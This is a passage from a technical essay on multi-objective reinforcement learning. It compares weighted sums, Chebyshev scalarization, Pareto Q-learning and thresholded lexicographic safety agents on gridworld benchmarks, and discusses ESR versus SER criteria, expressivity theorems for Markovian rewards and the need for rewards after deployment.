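| 50 | 14 | −34 | −62 | (12.71, −7.71) |
| 74 | 17 | −28 | −62 | (13.71, −8.33) |
| 124 | 19 | 10 | −28 | (18.61, −8.65) |

Without discounting, all ten routes are Pareto-optimal, because every larger treasure takes longer to reach. Any weighted sum of treasure and time amounts to subtracting a fixed penalty per step from the treasure's value. The farthest treasure is worth 123 more than the nearest and takes 18 more steps, so the farthest scores highest if the penalty is below about 6.8, and the nearest does if it is above. At that penalty the two tie, and the other eight score much less. An operator whose submarine has air for 15 steps would want the treasure worth 50, but no penalty per step makes that route score highest.

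Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained three kinds of agent on this task. Two of them used a version of Q-learning that estimates the future return on each objective separately and combines the estimates only when it chooses an action. One combined them with a weighted sum. The other used Chebyshev scalarization, which measures how far an option falls short of an ideal. The ideal, called the utopian point z, consists of the best value found on each objective plus a constant τ. An action with estimates Q then has the score

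max over objectives o of wₒ · |Qₒ − zₒ|

and the agent takes the action with the lowest score. For the mine, with equal weights and z at (10, 10), A is 10 tonnes short on zinc and scores 5. C is 10 short on copper and also scores 5. B is 6 short on each and scores 3, so it wins.

The third algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights. For every action in every square, it keeps a set of vectors, one for each trade-off it has found and can still reach from there. It computes these by adding the immediate reward to the discounted vectors available from the next square, then drops any vector that another dominates. One training run can therefore produce the whole Pareto front.

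Shah and Jeewa gave the scalarizing agents 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They trained an agent separately on each pair for 400,000 steps with a discount of 0.9, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. The weighted sum ended with two solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Chebyshev scalarization found those two and one more, usually the treasure worth 3 but in some runs the one worth 74 or 2. Pareto Q-learning found nine of the ten solutions. It settled after about 60,000 steps, whereas the other two methods kept changing until about 150,000.

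The weighted sum's result could have been calculated from the discounted returns in the table. Four of the 11 pairs of weights favour the nearest treasure and seven favour the farthest. More training or finer weights wouldn't have helped.

Pareto Q-learning found all nine solutions on the front under this discount, so it did slightly better than its score suggests. The treasure worth 24, which was counted as missed, is not on the front because its discounted return of (6.78, −7.46) is worse on both objectives than the (6.89, −6.13) for the treasure worth 16.

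The Chebyshev result is harder to explain. Scoring complete dives exactly, with Shah and Jeewa's 11 weight pairs and their τ of 4, selects five treasures, worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. The trained agents ended with three, and the third was never one of these five. This suggests that they weren't minimizing the Chebyshev score of the whole dive. A likely reason is that the agent reapplies the rule in every square to the rest of the dive, and the choice that looks best for the rest may not be best for the whole. Shah and Jeewa acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy. They also saw both scalarizing agents find solutions during training and then lose them, and they suspect a bias towards certain regions of the front.

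Hypervolume, a common summary measure, barely reflects the missing solutions. It is the area between the solutions found and a deliberately poor reference point, here no treasure and a time penalty of 50. The weighted sum found only the two end points but still covered 777.66 of a possible 801.84, or 97%.

The Deep Sea Treasure experiment uses only one small grid without chance events, and its designers made the front concave throughout, which is the worst case for a weighted sum. Shah and Jeewa also tried a larger gridworld called Four-Room, where the agent collects three kinds of object and the true front is unknown. With 64 sets of weights, the weighted sum found 12 solutions and Chebyshev scalarization found nine, the reverse of their order on Deep Sea Treasure. Pareto Q-learning could not be used on Four-Room because the sets it stores become too large. It does well on Deep Sea Treasure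 partly because that grid is tiny.

### When policies may randomize

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, dispute the common belief that weighted sums cannot find every Pareto-optimal policy. They study tasks with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, and no fixed end. Policies may randomize, for example by going left 70% of the time in a given state. They prove that the set of average returns these policies can achieve is convex, which means that if two returns are achievable, so is every point on the straight line between them. The set therefore has no dents in its boundary where weighted sums could miss a policy like B. They conclude that every Pareto-optimal average return maximizes the weighted sum for some set of weights.

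An older result helps explain this. A policy's average return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If one policy takes a given action in a given state in 20% of these weighted visits and another does so in 60%, there is a third policy that does so in 40% and is also halfway between the two for every other state and action. Average returns are sums of rewards weighted by these frequencies, so they mix in the same proportions.

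The coin toss from the mine example also works in Deep Sea Treasure, with a weighted coin. Suppose the submarine heads for the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and otherwise takes the nearest. Without discounting, it averages 14 steps and about 90 in treasure per dive. The treasure worth 50 also takes 14 steps, so this policy does far better on average, and by that measure it is no loss that the weighted sum never selects the route to the 50. But the operator with air for 15 steps would lose the submarine whenever it headed for the farthest treasure, which is 72% of dives.

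The theorem therefore corrects a claim about averages, but the complaint about single runs still holds. Even for averages, no choice of weights singles out an equal mixture of pit A and pit C. With equal weights, A, C and every random mixture of the two score 5, so an algorithm may return any of them. If copper's weight is 0.51, A alone scores highest. Lu and colleagues observe that most algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which excludes nearly all the Pareto-optimal returns.

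To fix this, they add a bonus to every objective, which is larger when the agent spreads out its action probabilities. At equal weights, the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the even coin. They report that an algorithm built on this idea matched or beat earlier methods on several simulated control tasks and gave more consistent results across random seeds. The bonus still doesn't help the clients who want ore after every run.

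### The rule and its timing

The Deep Sea Treasure experiment isn't evidence for deferred scalarization, because delaying a weighted sum doesn't add to the policies it can select. All three of Shah and Jeewa's agents received vector rewards. The agent with the weighted sum kept treasure and time separate until it had to choose an action, and it still found only the two end points.

A nonlinear rule can select a policy from the middle of the front even when the designer fixes the rule before learning, as the reward for the scarcer mineral did in the mine. For the operator with limited air, the designer could reward the submarine only for reaching a treasure within 15 steps, with a reward equal to the treasure's full value. This is a scalar reward, and reaching the treasure worth 50 maximizes it. Nineteen agents with deadlines from 1 to 19 steps would together find all ten treasures.

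These rewards slow learning because the agent earns nothing until the end, a drawback that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley raised about thresholds. The right policy is still optimal under the scalar reward, however. The failure to find B comes from using a weighted sum, whether the sum is taken early or late.

Pareto Q-learning still has a real advantage, but it is the same one a coverage set gave the bus operator. Nobody has to think of a deadline before training, because the operator can look at the finished list, see that 16 treasure takes only one more step than 8, and choose then. An operator who fixes a scalar reward before training can get the same list only by training an agent for every rule that might matter.

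### Putting safety first

Many people want an agent to put safety ahead of performance without specifying how much performance would justify a given loss of safety. A strict lexicographic ordering does this, but it considers performance only when options tie on safety, and exact ties are rare when values are continuous. Designers therefore use thresholded lexicographic choice, in which the agent treats all options that meet a safety threshold as equally safe and picks the one that performs best.

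This rule can select B. Suppose the owner requires 4 tonnes of zinc and then wants as much copper as possible. A fails because it has no zinc. B and C both meet the requirement, so their zinc counts as equal, and the rule selects B because it has more copper.

A forum commenter on the essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert called the lexicographic approach "truly multi-objective in the sense that there is no aggregation at all". This describes the procedure correctly, because the agent compares vectors and never computes a total. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues make the stronger claim that no scalar value can represent a lexicographic ordering, which is true for continuous values but not for a finite list of policies.

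For continuous values, the proof goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in the 1950s. Let safety s and performance p each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that some function u(s, p) ranked every pair correctly. At any safety level s, the pair (s, 1) beats (s, 0), so there is a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). The gaps for two different safety levels can't overlap, because everything at the higher level must outrank everything at the lower. Each gap contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each safety level would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so u cannot exist.

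This proof fails when there are finitely many policies. If the weight on safety is greater than the largest difference in performance between any two policies divided by the smallest nonzero difference in safety, no gain in performance can make up for a loss of safety. For example, if safety is the number of unbroken bottles and performance ranges from 0 to 50, a weight of 51 on each bottle reproduces the lexicographic ranking.

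In a finite task with discounted rewards, a weighted sum picks out the lexicographically best policy if the weight on safety is large enough. This works because the average returns form a polytope and the lexicographic optimum is one of its corners. Randomized policies create a continuum of returns even on a small board, so the weighted sum may put some inferior policies in the wrong order, but the agent only has to find the best one.

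No weighted sum selects B, so a large weight alone can't express the threshold. The designer must also cap the zinc total at 4 before weighting it. With a score of 3 × min(zinc, 4) + copper, A gets 10, C gets 12 and B gets 16. This score is nonlinear, but it is still a single number, and the designer can choose its formula before learning begins.

### Bottles, boxes and doors

If suitable scalars exist, they may still be hard to find. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) compared several lexicographic agents with a single-objective Q-learning agent on a series of gridworlds. In their forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that in this work on side effects, single-objective agents were sometimes "much more difficult and time-consuming" to tune to a safe policy than multi-objective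 ones, but they give no figures.

In each gridworld, the agent had a main task and could do damage while completing it. The safety reward was based on changes to the surroundings, so an agent that opened a door would lose a point and regain it by closing the door. The designers didn't need to list which side effects were bad. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues judged the results by a performance score that reflected the behaviour they actually wanted, which they hid from the agents.

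They also found a weakness in the lexicographic agents, which have only noisy estimates of safety and performance while learning. Suppose two actions are equally safe, but random error puts the estimated safety of one just below the threshold. A lexicographic rule rejects that action however well it performs, whereas the error would barely change a weighted sum. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, return to such problems and examine how overestimated values affect agents that learn vectors.

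In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) reused four of these gridworlds and published figures that let readers check the claim about tuning. In BreakableBottles, the agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five squares. It earns 25 for each delivery and loses 1 per step. It may carry both bottles at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares, so it drops something on about a quarter of those trips. Each broken bottle takes 50 off the hidden score. UnbreakableBottles has the same rules, except that the agent can pick dropped bottles up again. In Sokoban, the agent must move a box out of its way, and the quickest push leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. In Doors, the quickest route leads through two doors, which the agent should close behind it.

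Smith and colleagues compared a thresholded lexicographic agent with one that simply added the two estimates, and with a compromise that they call soft maximin. Maximin judges an option by its worst objective alone. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that almost any rule of this kind has a smooth version, in which the extreme objective counts most but the others still count a little. The best performer among the versions that Smith and colleagues tried transforms each objective's estimate x separately and then adds the results:

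f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

A gain of 3 becomes about 1.4, and a loss of 3 becomes about −19. A serious loss on one objective therefore outweighs large gains on the other, but the agent always has some reason to improve both.

Smith and colleagues trained every agent for 5,000 runs and repeated each experiment 100 times. They also multiplied the safety signal by various factors. For the plain sum, this is the same as changing the weights. The table shows the average hidden scores after training.

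| Task | Thresholded | Soft maximin | Plain sum | Sum, safety × 10 | Sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 | 35.75 | 36.00 |
| Doors | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | 40.00 | 4.36 | −4.00 | −4.00 | 40.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 43.63 | 43.64 | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.62 |

An unweighted sum of the original signals fails on the three tasks where damage matters most. With a weight of 100 on safety, the sum performs as well as the thresholded agent on all four tasks, as expected from the argument about finite sets of policies. These gridworlds therefore don't contain a policy that only a vector agent can find.

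The gridworld results offer some support for the claim that sums are harder to tune. Smith and colleagues tried five factors for the safety signal, from 0.01 to 100, and the sum did well on every task at only one of them. A factor of 10 looks adequate on the other tasks but not on Sokoban. The thresholded agent did well on every task at factors of 1 and 10, and changing the scale of the performance signal by a factor of 100 in either direction made almost no difference to it. Its designer doesn't need to know how many points a delivered bottle earns compared with a broken one, but does need to know the units of harm, because the threshold only makes sense in those units. When the safety signal shrank tenfold and the threshold stayed the same, the thresholded agent failed on the same three tasks as the plain sum.

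Soft maximin's advantage appears mainly during training. On BreakableBottles, its average score over the 5,000 training runs was 6.54, against 1.81 for the thresholded agent and 1.48 for the plain sum. Smith and colleagues trace the difference to the early runs, when the agent still takes many random actions. At that stage, every attempt to finish the task looks too risky, and a thresholded agent that can't meet its safety requirement is mostly indifferent to deliveries. In some repetitions, the thresholded agent made no progress on deliveries from about run 2,000 and didn't catch up until around run 4,000.

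To test this explanation, they rounded the estimates before applying soft maximin, so that the agent no longer registered small improvements. Its training score on BreakableBottles fell to 1.39 when they rounded the safety estimates to the nearest 100, and to −40.38 when they rounded the performance estimates as coarsely. The results fit the idea that the agent learns faster because it can respond to small changes in both objectives.

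Contrary to the abstract, soft maximin matched the thresholded agent's final performance on only three of the four tasks. On Sokoban it reached 4.36 instead of 40, and it needed a safety signal ten times as strong to solve the task.

In the same figures, the sum with a weight of 100 averaged 6.05 on BreakableBottles during training, close to soft maximin and well above the thresholded agent, a result that Smith and colleagues don't dwell on. It also scored slightly higher during training on the other three tasks than the thresholded agent did with its original signals. But its designer would have had to know in advance that 100 was enough and 10 was not. In Sokoban, the designer would get no warning of this during training, because the agent never receives the score that reveals the stuck box.

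## A two-step fairness task: when the order of scoring and adding matters

A coin toss would not have helped the mine owner who had promised ore to two clients, because she cared about every run rather than the average of many. If her utility function had been a weighted sum, scoring before adding and averaging would have given the same result as scoring afterwards, so she would not have had to choose an order. With other utility functions, the order can matter a great deal, especially when chance is involved.

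Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe a two-step task in which the order of scoring and adding matters. To illustrate, suppose a charity has two trucks, each carrying 4 tonnes of food, and two villages to supply, East and West. When the first truck leaves, only one road is open, and it is equally likely to lead to either village, so the reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4). Both roads are open for the second truck, and the charity's agent chooses where to send it. The charity wants to be fair, so its utility function is the smaller of the two villages' totals.

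Suppose the charity applies this function to each delivery and gives the agent the resulting number as its reward. Every truck brings 4 tonnes to one village and nothing to the other, and the smaller of 4 and 0 is 0. The agent receives 0 at every step whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

The table shows four policies for the second truck, with the totals they produce.

| Policy for the second truck | Totals after a run | Average totals | ESR | SER |
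|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the village that missed out | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Flip a coin | (4, 4) half the time, otherwise (8, 0) or (0, 8) | (4, 4) | 2 | 4 |
| Always go to East | (8, 0) or (4, 4) | (6, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Go to the same village again | (8, 0) or (0, 8) | (4, 4) | 0 | 4 |

The last two columns differ in when the utility function u comes in. For the expected scalarized return (ESR), the charity scores each run and then averages the scores. For the scalarized expected return (SER), it averages the totals over all runs and then scores the average:

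ESR = E[u(Σ γᵏ rₖ)]

SER = u(E[Σ γᵏ rₖ])

Flipping a coin for each truck leaves one village with nothing in half of all runs. This policy scores 0 in those runs and 4 in the rest, so its ESR is 2. Its average totals are (4, 4), so its SER is 4. Judged by SER, always sending both trucks to one village picked at random is as fair as dividing the food, because each village is picked equally often.

The right criterion depends on the task. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, give medical treatment as a case for ESR, because each patient cares about their own cure and side effects. Their case for SER is commuting, where an employee who wants to spend less time travelling may prefer the car even if an accident occasionally makes it slow. For the charity, the right criterion depends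 on whether the villages can store food between runs.

Weights don't help with either criterion. Each run delivers 8 tonnes in total, so with equal weights every policy ties at 4. If East's weight is 0.6, always going to East scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, more than any other policy, but West gets nothing in half the runs. As in Deep Sea Treasure, choosing the weights after learning wouldn't help.

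### Paying at the end of the run

To get 4 in every run, the agent needs a record of where the first truck went. If its state only shows that one truck is left, it will send that truck to the wrong village half the time, whether it always picks the same village or picks at random, and its ESR will be 2.

Defenders of scalar reward can fix this with two changes. The designer adds the running totals to the agent's state, creating what researchers call an augmented state, and gives no reward until the run ends, when the agent receives u(total) as a single number. After a first delivery to East, the agent's state is "one truck left, totals (4, 0)". Sending the second truck to West earns 4 points and sending it to East earns 0, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the right choice.

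The repair works for any utility function, as long as the runs end. Every reward in a run is zero except the last, which is u(total), so the average sum of rewards over runs is the ESR by definition. Both changes are necessary here. An agent that gets the final reward but can't see the totals still averages 2, and one that sees the totals but gets a score for each delivery still receives only zeros.

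With the repair, an agent making a run of 100 deliveries would get only one number with which to judge 99 or 100 decisions. The designer can sometimes spread the reward across the steps with a formula from Bowling and colleagues, which rewards each step with the change in utility since the step before. These changes add up to the final utility, apart from a constant. This doesn't help in the two-step task when the utility is the smaller total, because the smaller total is still 0 after the first truck. If the charity instead used √East + √West, the first delivery would give a reward of 2, and the second would give another 2 at the village that missed out or about 0.8 at the other.

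The state also grows. After 100 deliveries to two villages there are 101 possible pairs of totals, and with three villages there are 5,151 triples. If deliveries can be of any size, the agent can't list every possible total and has to generalize from similar ones. Critics of scalar reward also point out that the agent still has the whole vector in its state, although its reward is a single number.

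Still, the charity in this repair chooses its utility function before learning starts. People in this dispute often confuse two meanings of "early" and "late", which can refer to when somebody chooses the function or to when the calculation applies it. To maximize ESR, the agent must apply a nonlinear function after adding up the run's rewards, but the charity can have chosen that function years earlier.

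### Why averages are harder

No reward based on what happens within a run can do the same for SER, even if the agent has a perfect memory of the run. Always going to East produces average totals of (6, 2), and always going to West produces (2, 6), so each policy has an SER of 2. If the agent instead tosses a coin before each run to choose between these policies, the average totals are (4, 4) and the SER is 4.

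No scalar reward can reproduce these three scores. A mixture's expected reward is always an average of its component policies' expected rewards, so if going to East and going to West each earn x points on average, an agent that follows each policy half the time must also earn x. Under SER, a mixture can score higher than either component. The argument applies to every nonlinear utility function except those that rank average returns as a weighted sum would, such as the cube of a weighted sum.

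A defender of scalar reward could treat a whole year of deliveries as one run, keep totals for the year, and give the agent its reward on the last day. Over many deliveries the actual average will be close to the expected one, so the reward will be close to the SER. This is the same repair used for ESR, with a much longer run, and the agent has to learn from one number a year.

Vector rewards don't make SER easy either. Ding and colleagues tested agents on a small task called Space Traders, in which a ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg, it can take a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. The traders want to minimize average time while completing at least 88% of round trips.

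Of the nine policies that don't randomize, the best is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. (A ship that went out by the indirect route on a fifth of its trips and by teleporter on the rest, always returning indirectly, would just reach 88% and average 11.2, but the agents in the experiment were looking for a policy without chance.)

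An agent with separate values for success and time almost never found this policy. At planet B, the direct route back is faster than the indirect one and has a 90% chance of success, which looks good enough. But if the ship also came out by the direct route, only 81% of round trips succeed, because a tenth of the ships never reach B. The agent's running totals cover only the current run, so they leave out those failures, which happen in other runs. The reward for success arrives only at the end, so the agent's total for success at B is 0 whichever route it took to get there.

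The agent found the best policy in one of 20 training runs. When the researchers gradually lowered its learning rate to steady its estimates, it never found the best policy and always settled on going out indirectly and returning directly. They then changed the reward to subtract a point for a failed trip. The agent kept a total of the average reward for each action it had taken, so going out directly now left it with −0.1 at B, which was enough to rule out a direct return. With the new reward, it found the best policy in 10 of 20 runs, and in all 20 when the learning rate was gradually lowered.

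The success depended on the layout of the task. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the penalty, so that it no longer entered the agent's total at B, the agent with the same reward design found the best policy in 0 of 20 training runs. An algorithm that also estimated what happens in runs that never reach the current state did better on the original task, finding the best policy in 15 of 20 runs.

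These agents kept their objectives separate and applied the threshold only when they chose an action, but for SER this was still too early. The 88% threshold applies to a whole policy, so it can't be checked until that policy's averages are available. A trader with a list of the nine policies and their average returns could immediately see which one to choose.

A scalar reward can also handle SER if it keeps changing. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. They show that no fixed reward works for many such goals, and they recast the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. In the charity's case, the smaller of the two averages equals the lowest weighted sum that any choice of weights can give. The second player can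 therefore reward only deliveries to whichever village is behind on average, and switch when the other falls behind. The learner receives a single number at each step, as in Kubo and colleagues' method with shifting weights, but the player who sets that number has to track the two averages separately.

### Theorems about what a reward can express

Several mathematical results support parts of this account. They concern Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action.

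In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask when a single Markovian reward can replace a vector of rewards. They assume the user ranks policies only by their expected discounted return on each objective, so the question is about SER. The replacement must keep the same states, actions and discount factor, and it must rank all policies as the user does, including bad ones that nobody would choose. They prove that if any scalar reward meets these conditions, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

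The proof relies on the visit frequencies from the argument about randomized policies. If m(π) lists these frequencies for the policy π, then its expected return is R · m(π), where R lists the rewards. Suppose that two policies tie on every objective. The user must be indifferent between them, and so the scalar reward must give them the same score. The scalar score can therefore change only if the return on at least one objective changes. All these quantities are linear functions of m(π), and a linear function with this property has to be a weighted sum of the others. (Skalse and Abate also have to show that the policies cover enough of the space of visit frequencies for the argument to carry over from actual policies to the whole space.)

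So no Markovian reward can express the charity's SER ranking. The same is true of any rule that maximizes the smallest return, unless one objective has the lowest return under every policy and the others never matter. A scalar reward also cannot express a threshold such as the traders' 88%, unless every policy meets it, no policy exceeds it, or the two objectives rank policies identically.

Requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly is a strong condition. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy depends only on the state and doesn't randomize, a scalar reward always exists. For Space Traders, the designer could subtract a point for any action other than going out directly and returning indirectly, but this requires knowing the best policy in advance. Skalse and Abate defend their stronger condition by arguing that agents in complex tasks seldom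 find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the flawed ones correctly as well. Even the weaker condition can't always be met if the desired policy randomizes. They point out in their appendix that no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Their informal explanation of the theorem is less convincing. In it, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward on one objective and a reward on another, and its best choice may depend on what it has received so far. This is a good reason to want memory under ESR. But the theorem is about SER, where the agent could flip a coin each time and get equal averages without remembering anything.

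A second theorem in the same paper covers single runs. A cautious user might care about the logarithm of a run's return, or some other function that values each extra point less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if a Markovian reward's return ranks all conceivable runs as the original return does, it must be the original return rescaled and shifted. So a designer can't write a Markovian reward whose return is one of these cautious functions of the original.

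They allow an exception for tasks shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, so the state reveals the whole history. They give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward, and the reward would not work in other environments. Running totals use the same exception but require less knowledge. The designer needs to know the reward vectors and the utility function, but not the layout of the task.

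These expressiveness theorems show that a nonlinear function can't be moved inside the reward, but they don't show that anyone should wait to choose the function. Skalse and Abate themselves suggest training an agent on a fixed, smooth function of the expected returns, which the designer would choose before training. Their method is to estimate each return and adjust the policy in whatever direction increases the function.

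Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective and find a similar division. Reward machines, rewards with a small memory, can express tasks that a nonlinear function of the expected return cannot, and vice versa. In the charity example, memory helps with ESR, and applying a function to the average helps with SER. They consider only policies without memory and suspect that the most expressive of these 17 are too hard to optimize in general.

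#### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences instead of objectives. A goal, for them, is a ranking of histories, or of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their axioms come from the standard theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent.
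- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference that satisfies these four has a utility for each history, and the person maximizes its average. The designer can turn that utility into a reward by paying the change at each step, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened. To get a Markovian reward, the preference must also satisfy a fifth axiom. For any step t and any two continuations A and B,

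u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. So putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but may not create a difference. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward with such a discount exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

The axioms distinguish the charity's two criteria. Under ESR, a single delivery to East and a single delivery to West are each worth 0. Adding a delivery to East before each one gives sequences worth 0 and 4. No discount turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 4, so ESR violates the fifth axiom, though it satisfies the other four. If the state includes the running totals, the two deliveries to East count as different situations, and the violation disappears. Bowling and colleagues recommend enlarging the state in this way for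 a task in which the user dislikes risk.

SER fails earlier, at independence. Always East and always West each score 2, so by independence a coin toss between them should be no better than either, but it scores 4. Bowling and colleagues find that constraints on averages also violate independence. A lottery that meets the constraint is preferred to one that breaks it, but when each is mixed with the same third lottery, both mixtures can meet the constraint and the preference can reverse. Extra memory of the run cannot remove these violations.

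Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Skalse and Abate titled an earlier version of their paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False* and argued that some tasks that are natural to describe have no Markovian reward. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis, though the two groups agree on most of the mathematics. A defender of the hypothesis can exclude SER by insisting that goals satisfy independence, but a company with a legal limit on its average emissions seems to have a goal, and that goal violates independence.

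#### Objectives with different time preferences

Even a weighted sum with known weights can fail if the objectives have different discount factors. The equation from the transport plan used the same γ for minutes and credits. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value fades quickly. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights.

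| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent makes the same calculation and again prefers to play first, so it puts off work every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, it would have to remember that it had already played.

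Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and stay consistent over time, and that the combined preference ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. He also requires a method of combining that works for any set of objectives and ignores none of them. If the objectives can have different discount factors, the combined preference can meet all these conditions only if it depends on the past.

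The proof calculates the same value in two ways. The combined value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every state, by a theorem of John Harsanyi. The combined preference must also have its own discount factor γ to stay consistent over time. Objective i's value one step ahead is multiplied by wᵢγᵢ if we discount before combining, and by wᵢγ if we combine before discounting. These two factors can be equal for every objective only if all the discount factors are equal.

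Pitis fixes this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step, which adds one number per objective to the state. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now is worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work.

When the discount factors are constant, the designer can calculate every future weight on the first day and the agent only has to know the date, so this result doesn't support deferring the weights. Pitis has a doubt about his own repair, because it lets the first day's preferences determine the plan for all later days, and preferences may change. He therefore proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of earlier weights gradually fades. In a variant of the example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. With one moderate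 setting, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's preferences, that plan is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.20.

### Rewards after deployment

Running totals have another drawback, which Vamplew and Foale identified in 2026 and believe earlier research had overlooked. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning, because it only has to observe its state and follow its policy. An agent whose state includes running totals must keep receiving the reward vector for as long as it operates, even though its policy no longer changes. Without that vector, the charity's agent has no record of which village the first truck reached.

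This is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the same reward signals are available after training. It is harder for a robot. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle liquids using thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers, some of which served only to calculate the reward. A robot that must keep totals would still need this equipment after training, and it would stop working properly if a reward sensor failed, even if its other sensors still worked. Agents trained in simulators may have earned rewards based on internal variables that nobody can measure in the real world.

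Some tasks avoid this problem. If a task is deterministic, the agent may be able to work out the totals from the state, and if rewards come only at the end, there are no earlier rewards to add up. For other tasks, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model that predicts the reward vector from what the agent can observe. This should be easier than learning a reward from human preferences, because the true rewards are available as examples during training. Under SER with random rewards, an agent may already add up predicted average rewards during training, in which case it can keep doing so afterwards.

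Under ESR, the prediction can change which policy is best. Suppose the charity can hire a convoy instead of the two trucks, and the convoy always brings 3 tonnes to each village. An agent that can see where the first truck went should use the trucks, which score 4 points in every run. But a reward model trained on the first delivery learns the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which is (2, 2). An agent that relies on this average can't tell which village missed out, so it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2 points with the trucks. That agent should hire the convoy, which always scores 3.

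If the charity trained the agent with true rewards and then switched to the model, the agent would still send the trucks, and it would reach totals of (2, 2), which it had never encountered in training. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the reward model during training too, if the designer knows that true rewards won't be available later. In their example, the predicted totals after both trucks are then (6, 2) or (2, 6), worth 2 points, so the agent correctly learns to choose the convoy.

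The advice is risky in other cases, because averaging the rewards first hides the unfairness that ESR is meant to count. Suppose both trucks have to take whichever road is open. The true totals are (8, 0) or (0, 8), each worth 0, but the model predicts (4, 4), worth 4, so an agent trained on those predictions would turn down the convoy. It would be safer to put the predicted totals in the agent's state and use the true totals to score its training runs. Vamplew and Foale point towards something similar when they compare their problem to research on privileged information, where training uses facts that the agent won't have later.

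They present the need for continued rewards as a difference between multi-objective and conventional reinforcement learning. But the scalar agent that gets its reward at the end of the run needs the same running totals to act, and so needs the same sensors. The charity would need them under either kind of reward because it wants a fair result in every run when chance is involved.

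## Radiotherapy planning: clinicians choosing from a computed set of plans

Radiotherapy planning offers some evidence on the critics' claim that people find it easier to choose among actual outcomes than to set weights. In some hospitals, clinicians choose from a computed set of Pareto-optimal plans before they treat a patient. Gridworlds can't test the claim because nobody has to choose anything in them.

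In radiotherapy planning, a program uses a scan of the patient to calculate how the machine should aim and shape its beams. This is optimization rather than reinforcement learning, because no agent learns by trial and error from step-by-step rewards. But the clinician's choice is like the mine owner's. The beams pass through healthy organs on their way to the tumour, so past some point the only way to spare an organ is to give part of the target less radiation.

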